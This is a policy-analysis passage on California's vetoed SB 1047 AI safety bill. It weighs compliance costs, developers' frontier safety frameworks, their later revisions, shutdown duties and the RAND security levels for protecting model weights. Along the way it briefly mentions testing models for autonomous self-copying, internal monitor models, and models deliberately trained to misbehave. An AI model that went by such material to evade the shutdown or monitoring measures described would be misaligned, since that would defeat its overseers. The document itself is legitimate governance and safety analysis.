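Meta complained in June that the bill would require companies to meet standards that did not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a letter in which Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, said there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill called for. This could plausibly raise costs, because a developer that cannot buy or copy a test has to invent one. Anthropic agreed that best practice still required original research, but judged its own safety policy affordable.

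Google warned in a letter quoted by CalMatters that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders wrote that vague language could kill the state's technology industry. Both statements predate the final amendments, and neither quotation includes a cost or a length of delay.

In a June coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), signatories said the bill could slow progress by discouraging research, and that it amounted to gradually phasing out open-source AI near the frontier. They pointed out that researchers who study how models work and how to make them safe rely on open models. The bill could therefore have slowed researchers it did not regulate.

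Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year, CalMatters reported. Three of the top six open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking Stoica had helped devise. Without a forecast of what would happen if the bill failed, readers can't separate the bill's predicted effect from a trend that was already under way.

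### Supporters: the companies had already promised this

Supporters mainly argued that compliance would add little cost because developers were already doing the work or had said they would. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the press release on final passage, Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. In his reply to OpenAI, he specified the commitment to test large models for catastrophic risk. The argument is strongest for testing, but it does not by itself cover the yearly audit, the signed statement or the whistleblower channel, which a company could have lacked even if it tested its models thoroughly.

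In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and would not create exorbitant costs for startups training large models. It gave three reasons: the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing, the risk assessments broadly matched existing guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow, and the shutdown requirement applied only to models under a developer's own control.

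None of those reasons covered the heaviest duty in the draft, the auditor's certificate that the committee's June amendments had added. No developer was following such a procedure, so the committee had no example to cite. "Not onerous" therefore describes the version that reached Newsom, which no longer required the certificate, better than the version the committee was discussing.

In the FAQ *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written about an earlier draft, the bill's sponsors said that many leading developers already did testing and disclosure similar to what the bill required. They also said that nobody would have to wait for a government agency's approval before releasing a model. The final text didn't require approval either, so it wouldn't have delayed releases in that way.

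Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, called the compliance requirements "light" in an August 15 Fortune op-ed, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He said they closely matched what leading companies had promised the White House and the international AI summit in Seoul, though he still hoped for further amendments. He also conceded, as other supporters rarely did, that compliance would not be trivial for open-source models much more advanced than those of 2024. Wiener's office helped place the op-ed, so it was part of the campaign for the bill, although Bengio had no models to sell and would have had no duties under the bill.

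The supporters' argument depends on what developers would have done without a law:

Extra cost = what the law requires − what the company would have spent anyway

If the required testing costs $10 million a year and a company already spends $8 million on it, the law adds $2 million. But if competition would otherwise have pushed the company to cut that spending to $3 million, the law adds $7 million, even though the company's original commitment to testing was real.

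Supporters thought companies were likely to cut testing. Wiener told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face, and Bengio wanted legal duties because he did not trust voluntary ones to last. Both men could be right that the duties were cheap in 2024 and that companies might later want to escape them. But the bill would then have cost more over time than supporters implied when they compared it with current practice, and the extra money would have paid for the testing they feared losing.

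### Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic's judgment deserves particular weight because the company expected the bill to cover it and already followed a similar process. In July, it did not support the draft, but it reported that it had applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety tests and safeguards tied to a model's abilities, to two major product launches. It had found the policy a "reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model.

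That was a statement about a policy that Anthropic had written and could change whenever it liked, not an estimate of the cost of SB 1047. According to the same letter, leaders including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent several months drafting and refining the policy, and then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. This is the closest any of the letters comes to a staffing figure. It suggests that the first protocol would have taken a lot of senior staff time at a developer starting from nothing, and much less at one that could adapt an existing policy.

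In a letter to Newsom on August 21, after the amendments, Anthropic said that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He also wrote that Anthropic's earlier fear that the bill might hinder innovation had been "greatly reduced".

Amodei called the burden feasible given the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse, but he did not say it was low. He thought the remaining burdens would be manageable if the state implemented the bill judiciously. He worried about injunctions, and also that auditors might focus on matters far from safety. He blamed the bill's proponents for much of the opposition because they had been slow to see the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens.

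Anthropic had its own interests, since a law requiring protocols would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one. Anthropic complained that some companies still had none. Its assessment also covered only "companies like ours", meaning large developers with safety teams. Still, unlike Wiener and Bengio, Anthropic would have had to pay for compliance.

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents the day after Amodei wrote to the governor. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, more accurately described Anthropic's position as cautious favor. Andrews also quoted Joel Burke, a policy analyst at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Burke thought the bill would put an undue burden on open-source developers by making them assure the state that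 nobody would use their models in certain ways.

### The Encina study

The only economic study to feature in the debate was Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a six-page slide deck dated August 12. Encina prepared it for the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the coalition against the bill. The study concluded that substantial portions of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state because of SB 1047.

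The deck contains no analysis that could support that conclusion. Encina did not estimate what any duty would cost or how likely any company was to leave, and did not compare companies' costs inside and outside California. Most of the deck documents the industry's size. For example, AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, about 53 percent of the world total. Those figures show how much California could lose if the industry left, but they are not evidence that it would leave.

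Encina's employment figures were also far too broad. They covered every California workplace in an official category for research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding only nanotechnology and biotechnology. The category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also a great deal of research unrelated to AI. In 2023 it had 3,496 workplaces and 111,259 employees, who earned $24 billion and, by Encina's estimate, paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

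An estimate of the risk to that tax revenue would need at least two more numbers:

Expected yearly loss = $1.86 billion × covered developers' share of the tax × increase in the chance of leaving

If covered developers paid 5 percent of the tax and the bill made them 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss would be $9.3 million a year. If both numbers were 50 percent, it would be $465 million. These inputs are invented, but the fifty-fold difference shows how much the result depends on what Encina left out. The calculation also doesn't measure compliance costs or delay. Encina thought developers who left would most naturally go to other American states, and a developer that moved to Texas would reduce California's tax revenue but keep training models.

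The deck also contains a plain arithmetic error. Encina described a rise in California's capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion over ten years as a 32 percent increase. The correct calculation is:

($17.6 billion − $7.6 billion) ÷ $7.6 billion ≈ 132 percent

The error is probably a dropped digit, and it weakens Encina's own case by making revenue growth look much slower than it was. Encina acknowledged that AI companies produced only part of this revenue. On August 21, the Chamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* repeated the 32 percent figure and the prediction that companies would close or leave. By then, the August amendments had changed the draft Encina had examined.

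Encina rightly acknowledged that the industry was too young for anyone to quantify the loss easily, though its headline conclusion did not reflect that caution. It was also right that uncertainty about liability could be costly in itself. Researchers had shown in 2023 that a single automated attack could get around the safety training of several leading models, so a developer might reasonably wonder what it could promise about its own models. It may pay for legal advice, insurance or extra tests, and its investors may demand a higher return, even if no court ever finds a violation. The change to a reasonable care standard probably reduced this uncertainty but did not remove it.

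Some of the uncertainty Encina described was less justified. Quoting Andreessen Horowitz, it asked whether salaries and data purchases counted towards the $100 million threshold, which they did not. Its question about earlier training runs was more reasonable, because the bill left their treatment unclear.

### The numbers that each side did give

The letters and analyses contain many figures, but none measures how much a covered developer would have paid to comply or how long compliance would have delayed it.

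| Source | Date in 2024 | Version of the bill | Main figures offered | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | June 18 | With the June amendments | $100 million in computing | Which models the bill covered |
| Anthropic | July 23 | July | Two launches; "a number of months" of leaders' work | Experience with its own policy |
| Andreessen Horowitz | August 2 | July | Three models above 3×10^25 operations; funding above $100 million | The size of models and startups |
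| Encina Advisors | August 12 | July | 111,259 jobs; $1.86 billion in income tax | A whole research sector |
| Bengio | August 15 | Before the final amendments | $100 million to train a model | Which models the bill covered |
| OpenAI | August 21 | August | None | – |
| Senator Scott Wiener's office | August 21 | August | None | – |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | August 22 | August | $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year | The value of generative AI |
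| California Chamber of Commerce | August 23 | August | 35 of the 50 leading AI companies | How much of the industry was in California |

OpenAI, Google and Meta could have estimated the cost better than anyone else, since each knew what it spent on testing, security and legal review. None of them published an estimate, which is weak evidence that the cost was modest, because a large figure would have helped their case against the bill. But companies also have ordinary reasons to keep such numbers private, and Anthropic, which was more favorable to the bill, did not publish its costs either.

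### What the veto message said about cost

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom (2024) did not estimate the cost of compliance or say that the bill would delay any model.

Two passages in his message come close to discussing the cost of compliance. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he did not say which duty would curtail innovation, or how. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. This is misleading as a point about cost, because the duties attached to a model and its modified copies, not to each task. Giving a covered model one more harmless job would not in itself have required another assessment.

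Newsom also said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Encina had used the same figure, which it took from a Forbes list of promising privately held companies. The list leaves out Google and Meta and includes many startups that the bill would not have covered.

Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. A bill that addressed this objection could have cost the industry more than the one he vetoed, because it might have covered small, specialized models and the many companies that make them.

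## How much of this were the leading developers already doing?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which SB 1047 would probably have covered, had already published policies for testing their models for catastrophic risk when Newsom vetoed the bill. Meta and xAI had only promised to write one. The bill would have added only what it required beyond those policies and promises, so the added burden would have varied a good deal between companies.

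### The three published frameworks

Such a policy is usually called a frontier safety framework. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, and if the model reaches a threshold the developer set in advance, the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards before continuing.

Anthropic (2023) published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and that version was still in force when the bill was vetoed. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic put its models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to run tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective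 compute", a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in method. If a model came close to ASL-3 before the security required for that level was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December. OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower. It planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The chief executive or a delegate would make the final decision, which the board could overrule.

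Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It planned tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and said it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. But it called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it only by early 2025. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, objected that the company often used the word "aim" but never "commit". SB 1047 would have required Google DeepMind to turn these aims into rules, because a developer's protocol had to say that following it was a condition of training the model, operating it or giving outsiders access.

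### The Seoul promise, and the companies with nothing published

Sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft as well as the three above, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess severe risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

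The commitments were weakest on outside checks. Companies only had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others helped assess their risks and whether they followed their own frameworks.

For a company that already had a framework, signing the Seoul commitments added little work. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments just before the Paris summit, it pointed to the framework it had published in December 2023. Meta and xAI had more to do, because neither had a published framework at the time of the veto, although Magic, a much smaller company, had one by July 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists Meta and xAI among twelve companies with published policies by March 2025. Both therefore published within about six months of the veto, around the time of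 the Seoul deadline.

That matters because xAI was the first developer known to have passed the bill's computing threshold. Three leading developers already had safety protocols in 2024, but xAI, which the bill would probably have covered first, did not. Still, the bill would have taken effect on January 1, 2025, only about six weeks before the Paris summit. Its requirement for a written plan would have brought forward a document that Meta and xAI had already promised.

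Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that at least two signatories had published frameworks but that it was unclear how far they had implemented them. Where the institute recorded substantial implementation, it relied on the companies' own answers to a survey.

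### Comparing the duties with practice

The table below compares the bill's main duties with what each company had published or promised by September 2024. "Done" means the company had a policy in force covering most of the duty. "Partly" means it did less than the bill required, or had only promised to do the work. "Not done" means none of its public commitments covered the duty, though it may have done some of the work privately. Meta and xAI have the same marks because both were judged on the same evidence, the Seoul commitments.

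| Duty under SB 1047 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Done | Done | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Testing for catastrophic misuse | Done | Done | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Safeguards | Done | Done | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Shutdown capability | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Security | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
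| Replicable test records | Partly | Partly | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Outside audit | Not done | Partly | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Signed compliance statement | Not done | Not done | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Incident report | Partly | Not done | Not done | Not done | Not done |

All five companies had promised to stop work in extreme circumstances, but none had described a way to shut down every copy of a model under its control, which the bill required. Anthropic came closest, with a plan to be able to restrict access to ASL-3 models in an emergency. Anthropic was defending its ASL-2 models against opportunistic attackers, while the bill specifically mentioned skilled and well-funded ones. It was already preparing to defend against stronger attackers, because its policy required those defenses before it trained an ASL-3 model.

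The rating for records is "partly" because Anthropic and OpenAI documented their test results, and Anthropic promised to publish them where possible. Neither company promised to record enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

Even where a company had done most of the work, the bill reached further in three respects.

**Smaller disasters.** Anthropic and OpenAI both set their threshold for economic catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the bill set its threshold at $500 million. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage to a power grid would have been a critical harm under the bill but far below either company's threshold. The gap probably matters less for testing than it looks, since developers test for abilities and not dollar amounts. If a model can break into well-defended systems unaided, the same test will reveal it whether the likely damage is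 $2 billion or $200 billion. But a company's written assessment would have had to consider the smaller disaster, and the company might have needed safeguards for less capable models.

Taking reasonable care under SB 1047 might have meant testing for better-funded tampering than Anthropic did. Its tests allowed for modifications costing less than 1 percent of what it had spent on training, or less than $1 million for a model that cost $100 million. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuning by others that cost up to $10 million. The gap narrows as models get more expensive and closes at a training cost of $1 billion, 1 percent of which is $10 million.

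OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology for "external impact", so its medium-risk limit did not apply to work inside the company. The bill required an assessment before internal use as well as external use. Anthropic's planned ASL-3 safeguards covered both.

### What would have been new for everyone

No developer had arranged a yearly audit of the kind the bill required. OpenAI had promised that qualified outsiders would check its risk ratings, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. But its internal advisory group would decide how often, and the outsiders would check test results rather than compliance with a law. Anthropic suggested outside audits only for ASL-4, a safety level it had not yet defined, and Google DeepMind said it would explore how to involve third parties.

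OpenAI's plan was more demanding than the bill in one way. In a worked example, OpenAI waits for an outside audit before approving a risky model for release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". SB 1047 would never have required developers to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

No leading developer was sending the state a signed statement either. Anthropic's nearest equivalent was a quarterly report to its board, in which its Responsible Scaling Officer had to list any failures to implement the policy. Much of the same information could have gone into the bill's yearly statement, but a senior executive would have had to sign that statement and send it to an official who could sue the company.

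Anthropic planned to tell other AI companies about incidents once it had ASL-3 models, and the Seoul signatories promised to "work toward information sharing". None of them had promised to tell a government within 72 hours, as the bill required. The bill's whistleblower channel was partly new. Anthropic planned to allow anonymous reports of breaches of its policy, but only as part of reaching ASL-3. None of the three frameworks had a clear counterpart to the bill's duty to make a model's actions traceable.

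Wiener was largely right that the bill turned voluntary commitments into law for the protocol, the tests and the safeguards, though Meta and xAI had not yet published how they would keep their commitments. The audit, the signed statement and the 72-hour report went beyond those commitments, but none of them required the scientific work that the tests did.

The gap has since narrowed somewhat without SB 1047. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's policy by February 2026 provided for a yearly third-party review of whether the company had kept its main procedural commitments. This is close to the audit SB 1047 would have required, except that Anthropic could cancel the review.

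### The freedom to change a voluntary policy

The largest thing the bill would have added was legal force. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, and all three companies with early frameworks have revised theirs since the veto. Anthropic issued seven new versions between October 2024 and May 2026. Google DeepMind issued at least three between February 2025 and April 2026, the latest being its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

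Some revisions added requirements for the company. In 2025, OpenAI supplemented its existing reports on models' abilities with "Safeguards Reports", which explain how it designs protections and verifies that they work. Other revisions relaxed a requirement, and of these, Anthropic's are the best documented.

The first came in October 2024, about two weeks after the veto. Anthropic admitted that it had completed its latest round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That cut the number of scheduled rounds from four a year to two.

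Anthropic admitted three other lapses in the same review. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area it had not designed the tests to give the safety margin the policy required. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered better, which the policy arguably did not allow without an amendment. The last case shows why a developer might want flexibility to improve its tests as well as to save effort. In its July 2024 letter on the bill, Anthropic compared such policies to "wet clay" and warned that strict rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

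In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders and from any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first had to apply it to its models. There is no evidence that a model would have been late without the change.

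The biggest change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain. Version 3.0 also changed protection against theft by state-level attackers from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it added regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

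Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous because the tests could not show whether a model had crossed them, and governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful competitors would take the lead.

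This freedom has apparently not been worth much for the safeguards Anthropic has built, since it reported implementing ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". It was worth more for safeguards Anthropic had not built, because under the old policy a model that crossed the next threshold could have forced it to choose between a very expensive security program and a pause of unknown length. Anthropic avoided that choice by rewriting the policy. Nobody can say how much time this saved, partly because Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. An exception added in October 2024 would also have let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

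### How much of that freedom the bill would have removed

The California Legislature expected developers to revise their protocols under SB 1047, and the bill required each protocol to describe how the company could modify it. A company that made a material change would have had 30 days to publish the new version. Anthropic's 2023 rule was stricter, since the company had promised to update the published text before any change took effect. The longer testing interval would therefore have been legal under the bill, provided the new protocol still met the standard of reasonable care.

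A developer could not have departed from the current text of its protocol first and amended it afterwards, because the bill required it to implement the protocol "as written". Finishing a round of tests three days late would have been a violation. If the delay caused no harm or imminent danger, the developer would not have been fined, but an auditor would have had to report it. A sensible company would have set looser deadlines from the start.

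The bill also limited how far a company could weaken its protocol. A court could consider whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer that relaxed its rules alone would have looked worse than its peers, but the comparison would have offered little protection if they all relaxed their rules together. Williams and Freund worry about something like this happening voluntarily, with other companies using Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

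SB 1047 would have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have removed that ban by revising its protocol, and the ban had no exception for keeping up with competitors. It would have been the bill's most direct conflict with Anthropic's later reasoning. Williams and Freund point out that, under version 3.0, Anthropic could publish a report finding the risk unacceptably high and still justify releasing a model. Under SB 1047, such a report would have been useful evidence for the Attorney General. Anthropic could have answered that most of the risk came from other companies' models and that its own added little, and it is hard to say how a court would have ruled.

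Supporters of the bill would say that removing this freedom was the purpose. Wiener and Bengio both argued in 2024 that developers might break voluntary promises under commercial pressure, and there was already some evidence of this. At a summit in 2023, four major developers had agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anthropic itself complained in its August letter to Newsom that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety policies. The 2026 rewrite was a stronger example for the supporters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described it as abandoning many previous commitments, including one not to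 proceed when that would be dangerous.

The supporters' argument is sound, but it also means that the more broken promises the law prevented, the more it would have cost developers.

Companies could also have protected their freedom by promising less in the legally binding document. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic meets those requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 1047 required a "written and separate" protocol, so a developer could have done the same, with a protocol that met the legal standard and a more ambitious policy it could change freely.

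## Could the final bill have delayed a training run?

Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol, the ability to shut the model down, and reasonable cybersecurity. No official had to approve any of these, so the only delay would have been the time the developer took to put them in place.

A run of this size takes months to prepare anyway, because the company has to obtain and connect chips, collect data and test its methods on small models. None of that counts as training a covered model, so it could have continued while other staff worked on the legal requirements. A requirement would have delayed the run only if meeting it took longer than these preparations.

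In September, the law firm Pillsbury (2024) warned that developers would face "significant testing, governance, and reporting hurdles" before training could start. The bill did impose governance and reporting requirements before training, but developers only had to plan their tests by then, not run them. The last pre-training requirement was a catch-all duty to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risk. It is hard to say what this would have added before a model existed, though it gave the Attorney General another possible argument against a developer.

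### The written protocol

The best evidence on drafting time comes from Anthropic, whose leaders spent "a number of months" on its first policy. No other company had published one they could copy. A newcomer in 2025 could have started from at least four published frameworks, so it would probably have needed less time.

A company that already had a framework would still have had to adapt it to the bill, which listed six things that the protocol had to describe "in detail", including how the developer would carry out its legal duties and when it would shut a model down. This would probably have taken weeks of work by lawyers and safety staff, most of whom would not otherwise have been setting up the hardware for a training run.

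Anthropic objected that nobody can specify every later test before a training run that lasts months. This was a fair criticism of the July draft, but most of it does not apply to the final bill, which required the protocol to identify a "testing procedure". A developer could have committed to testing at set points during training whether the model could help with biological weapons, named the team responsible and explained how that team would choose its tests. The team could then have picked the tests months later. If the developer changed the procedure during the run, it would have had 30 days to publish the new version and could have continued training in the meantime.

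The final bill still required the developer to explain how its testing would deal with the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one. A vague promise to run suitable tests would not have been enough, because outsiders had to be able to check compliance, but a very specific promise would have needed frequent amendment.

The bill defined a protocol as managing the risks of "covered models", in the plural, so one protocol could apparently have served several models. The developer would have checked that it still fitted each new one. A large round of fine-tuning, even by the original developer, could also have created a new covered model, so a company might have gone through the pre-training list twice in one project. The second time, it would mostly have confirmed that everything was still in place.

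### Shutdown

Developers can easily stop a training run, and routinely do so to replace failed chips or fix errors before resuming from a saved copy. But the bill also required them to be able to stop every copy and modified version of the finished model that they controlled. None of these exist before the first run, so developers would have needed a system for tracking and stopping the ones they made later.

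A large company makes many versions of its models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, describes several kinds that AI companies run internally: models without safeguards, which staff use in safety tests; models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave; and models that do internal jobs such as monitoring other models. The post recommends keeping an inventory of them all. A good inventory would have given a company much of what it needed for a full shutdown, since it would otherwise have had to find the copies first.

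The bill's shutdown requirement covered copies of a model "controlled by" the developer, but did not specify whether that included a copy on another company's cloud. The answer might have depended on the developer's contract with that company. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but that would have mattered little before training, when nobody yet relied on the model.

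No one has published an estimate of how long this work would take. A company that already tracks its models could plausibly build and rehearse the procedure in a few weeks, and most of the system would carry over to the next model.

### How much security was "reasonable"?

Cybersecurity was the precondition most likely to delay a training run, and its cost is the hardest to estimate because the bill did not specify a level of security. It required "reasonable" protections appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers).

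*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a scale for comparing the possibilities. It draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
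| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

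Outsiders have had to guess where companies stand on this scale. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed leading developers broadly at SL3 and credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures. The post also lists recent lapses at Anthropic, including one in April in which unauthorized users reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

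These estimates suggest that developers took about two years to rise less than one security level. They kept training and releasing models throughout, which is evidence that a company can reach SL3 without stopping its work. A newcomer would have had more security work to do. Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024.

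The bill's reference to advanced persistent threats suggests that developers would have needed at least SL3, since SL2 does not protect against insiders or determined criminals. If a court had expected a developer to keep out foreign intelligence agencies, it would have needed SL4. But the bill did not say that the protections had to defeat every such attacker, and Pillsbury read it as letting developers match their security to the model's risk. A developer would have had to make that judgment before training, when it could only predict what the model would be able to do.

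The bill also required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from federal and state agencies. In 2024, a developer at SL3 could have pointed out that its competitors were no better protected. A developer would have found it harder to defend the attitude described in The Washington Times (2024), in which Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI said a lab's security official had dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The account is third-hand, but a company that reasoned this way would have struggled to show that it had considered skilled attackers at all.

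A developer could consider its security adequate when a court would not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework as recommending only SL2 for models that could help someone cause mass casualties with certain weapons. Google DeepMind acknowledged that theft of such a model could be highly damaging, but thought that higher security and "the resulting costs to innovation" were probably not warranted. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that SL2 is not designed to stop the sophisticated attackers named in the bill.

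The legal minimum could have risen over time. From 2027, developers would have had to consider the Government Operations Agency's yearly guidance, and a company that ignored a specific recommendation would have had a harder time defending itself in court. Although the protocol and shutdown system would have taken much less work after the first model, a developer might have needed to improve its security for each generation, because more capable models would have been more dangerous if stolen.

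### What higher security costs in money and speed

Most published cost estimates are for SL5. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget and perhaps five years of research, though he warned that his estimate was not well calibrated. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centers would require tens of billions of dollars and probably government support. Nevo added that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

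A duty of reasonable protection could hardly have required SL5 security in 2025, since RAND had called it "currently not possible" in 2024. In June 2024 the legislature removed an explicit ban on starting dangerous training runs. That makes it less likely that the security clause implied such a ban, though someone could argue that it is unreasonable to train a model that needs security nobody can provide.

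Suppose a developer needed 40 security staff to reach a lower level of security, at a full cost of $500,000 each. That comes to $20 million a year, or one-fifth of the $100 million in computing costs above which the bill would have covered a model. Anthropic hired a team of roughly that size without the bill, so most of this would not have been an added cost for the company. A newcomer might have had to add nearly all of that spending, though it would have wanted some of the staff anyway to protect such an expensive model.

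Strict security can also slow daily research, and a lasting slowdown matters more than a late start. RAND found that SL4 demands significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed sharply about how large those compromises would be. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limiting the rate at which data can leave a system would barely affect legitimate work or severely harm it.

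*Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), by a member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, describes how this could affect researchers. They would wait for approval to run experiments or use new tools, see fewer results from other teams and have less access to the newest models. The author expected safety research to suffer at least as much as work on making models more capable, because much safety research involves probing the most powerful model available, but still considered the tradeoff worthwhile. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information common in secret government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies.

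Even a small slowdown adds up. If security rules make researchers 10 percent less productive, work that would have taken six months takes about 6.7:

6 months ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6.7 months

The company loses those three weeks again in every similar period, whereas it writes its first protocol only once.

At SL5, security could determine how a company trains its models. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the systems that handle a model's weights inside a single facility and physically limiting how quickly data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to spread one training run across several sites. It also calls for security features in AI chips that take years to develop, so a company could not add them in the last months before a run. The goal is for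 companies to prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Nevo points out that preparing in this way need not slow anything, because a company can develop the tools without using them yet. Anthropic is doing some of this work voluntarily. The May version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic 2026) included "moonshot" security research, and in October the company added goals for the physical security of its data centers.

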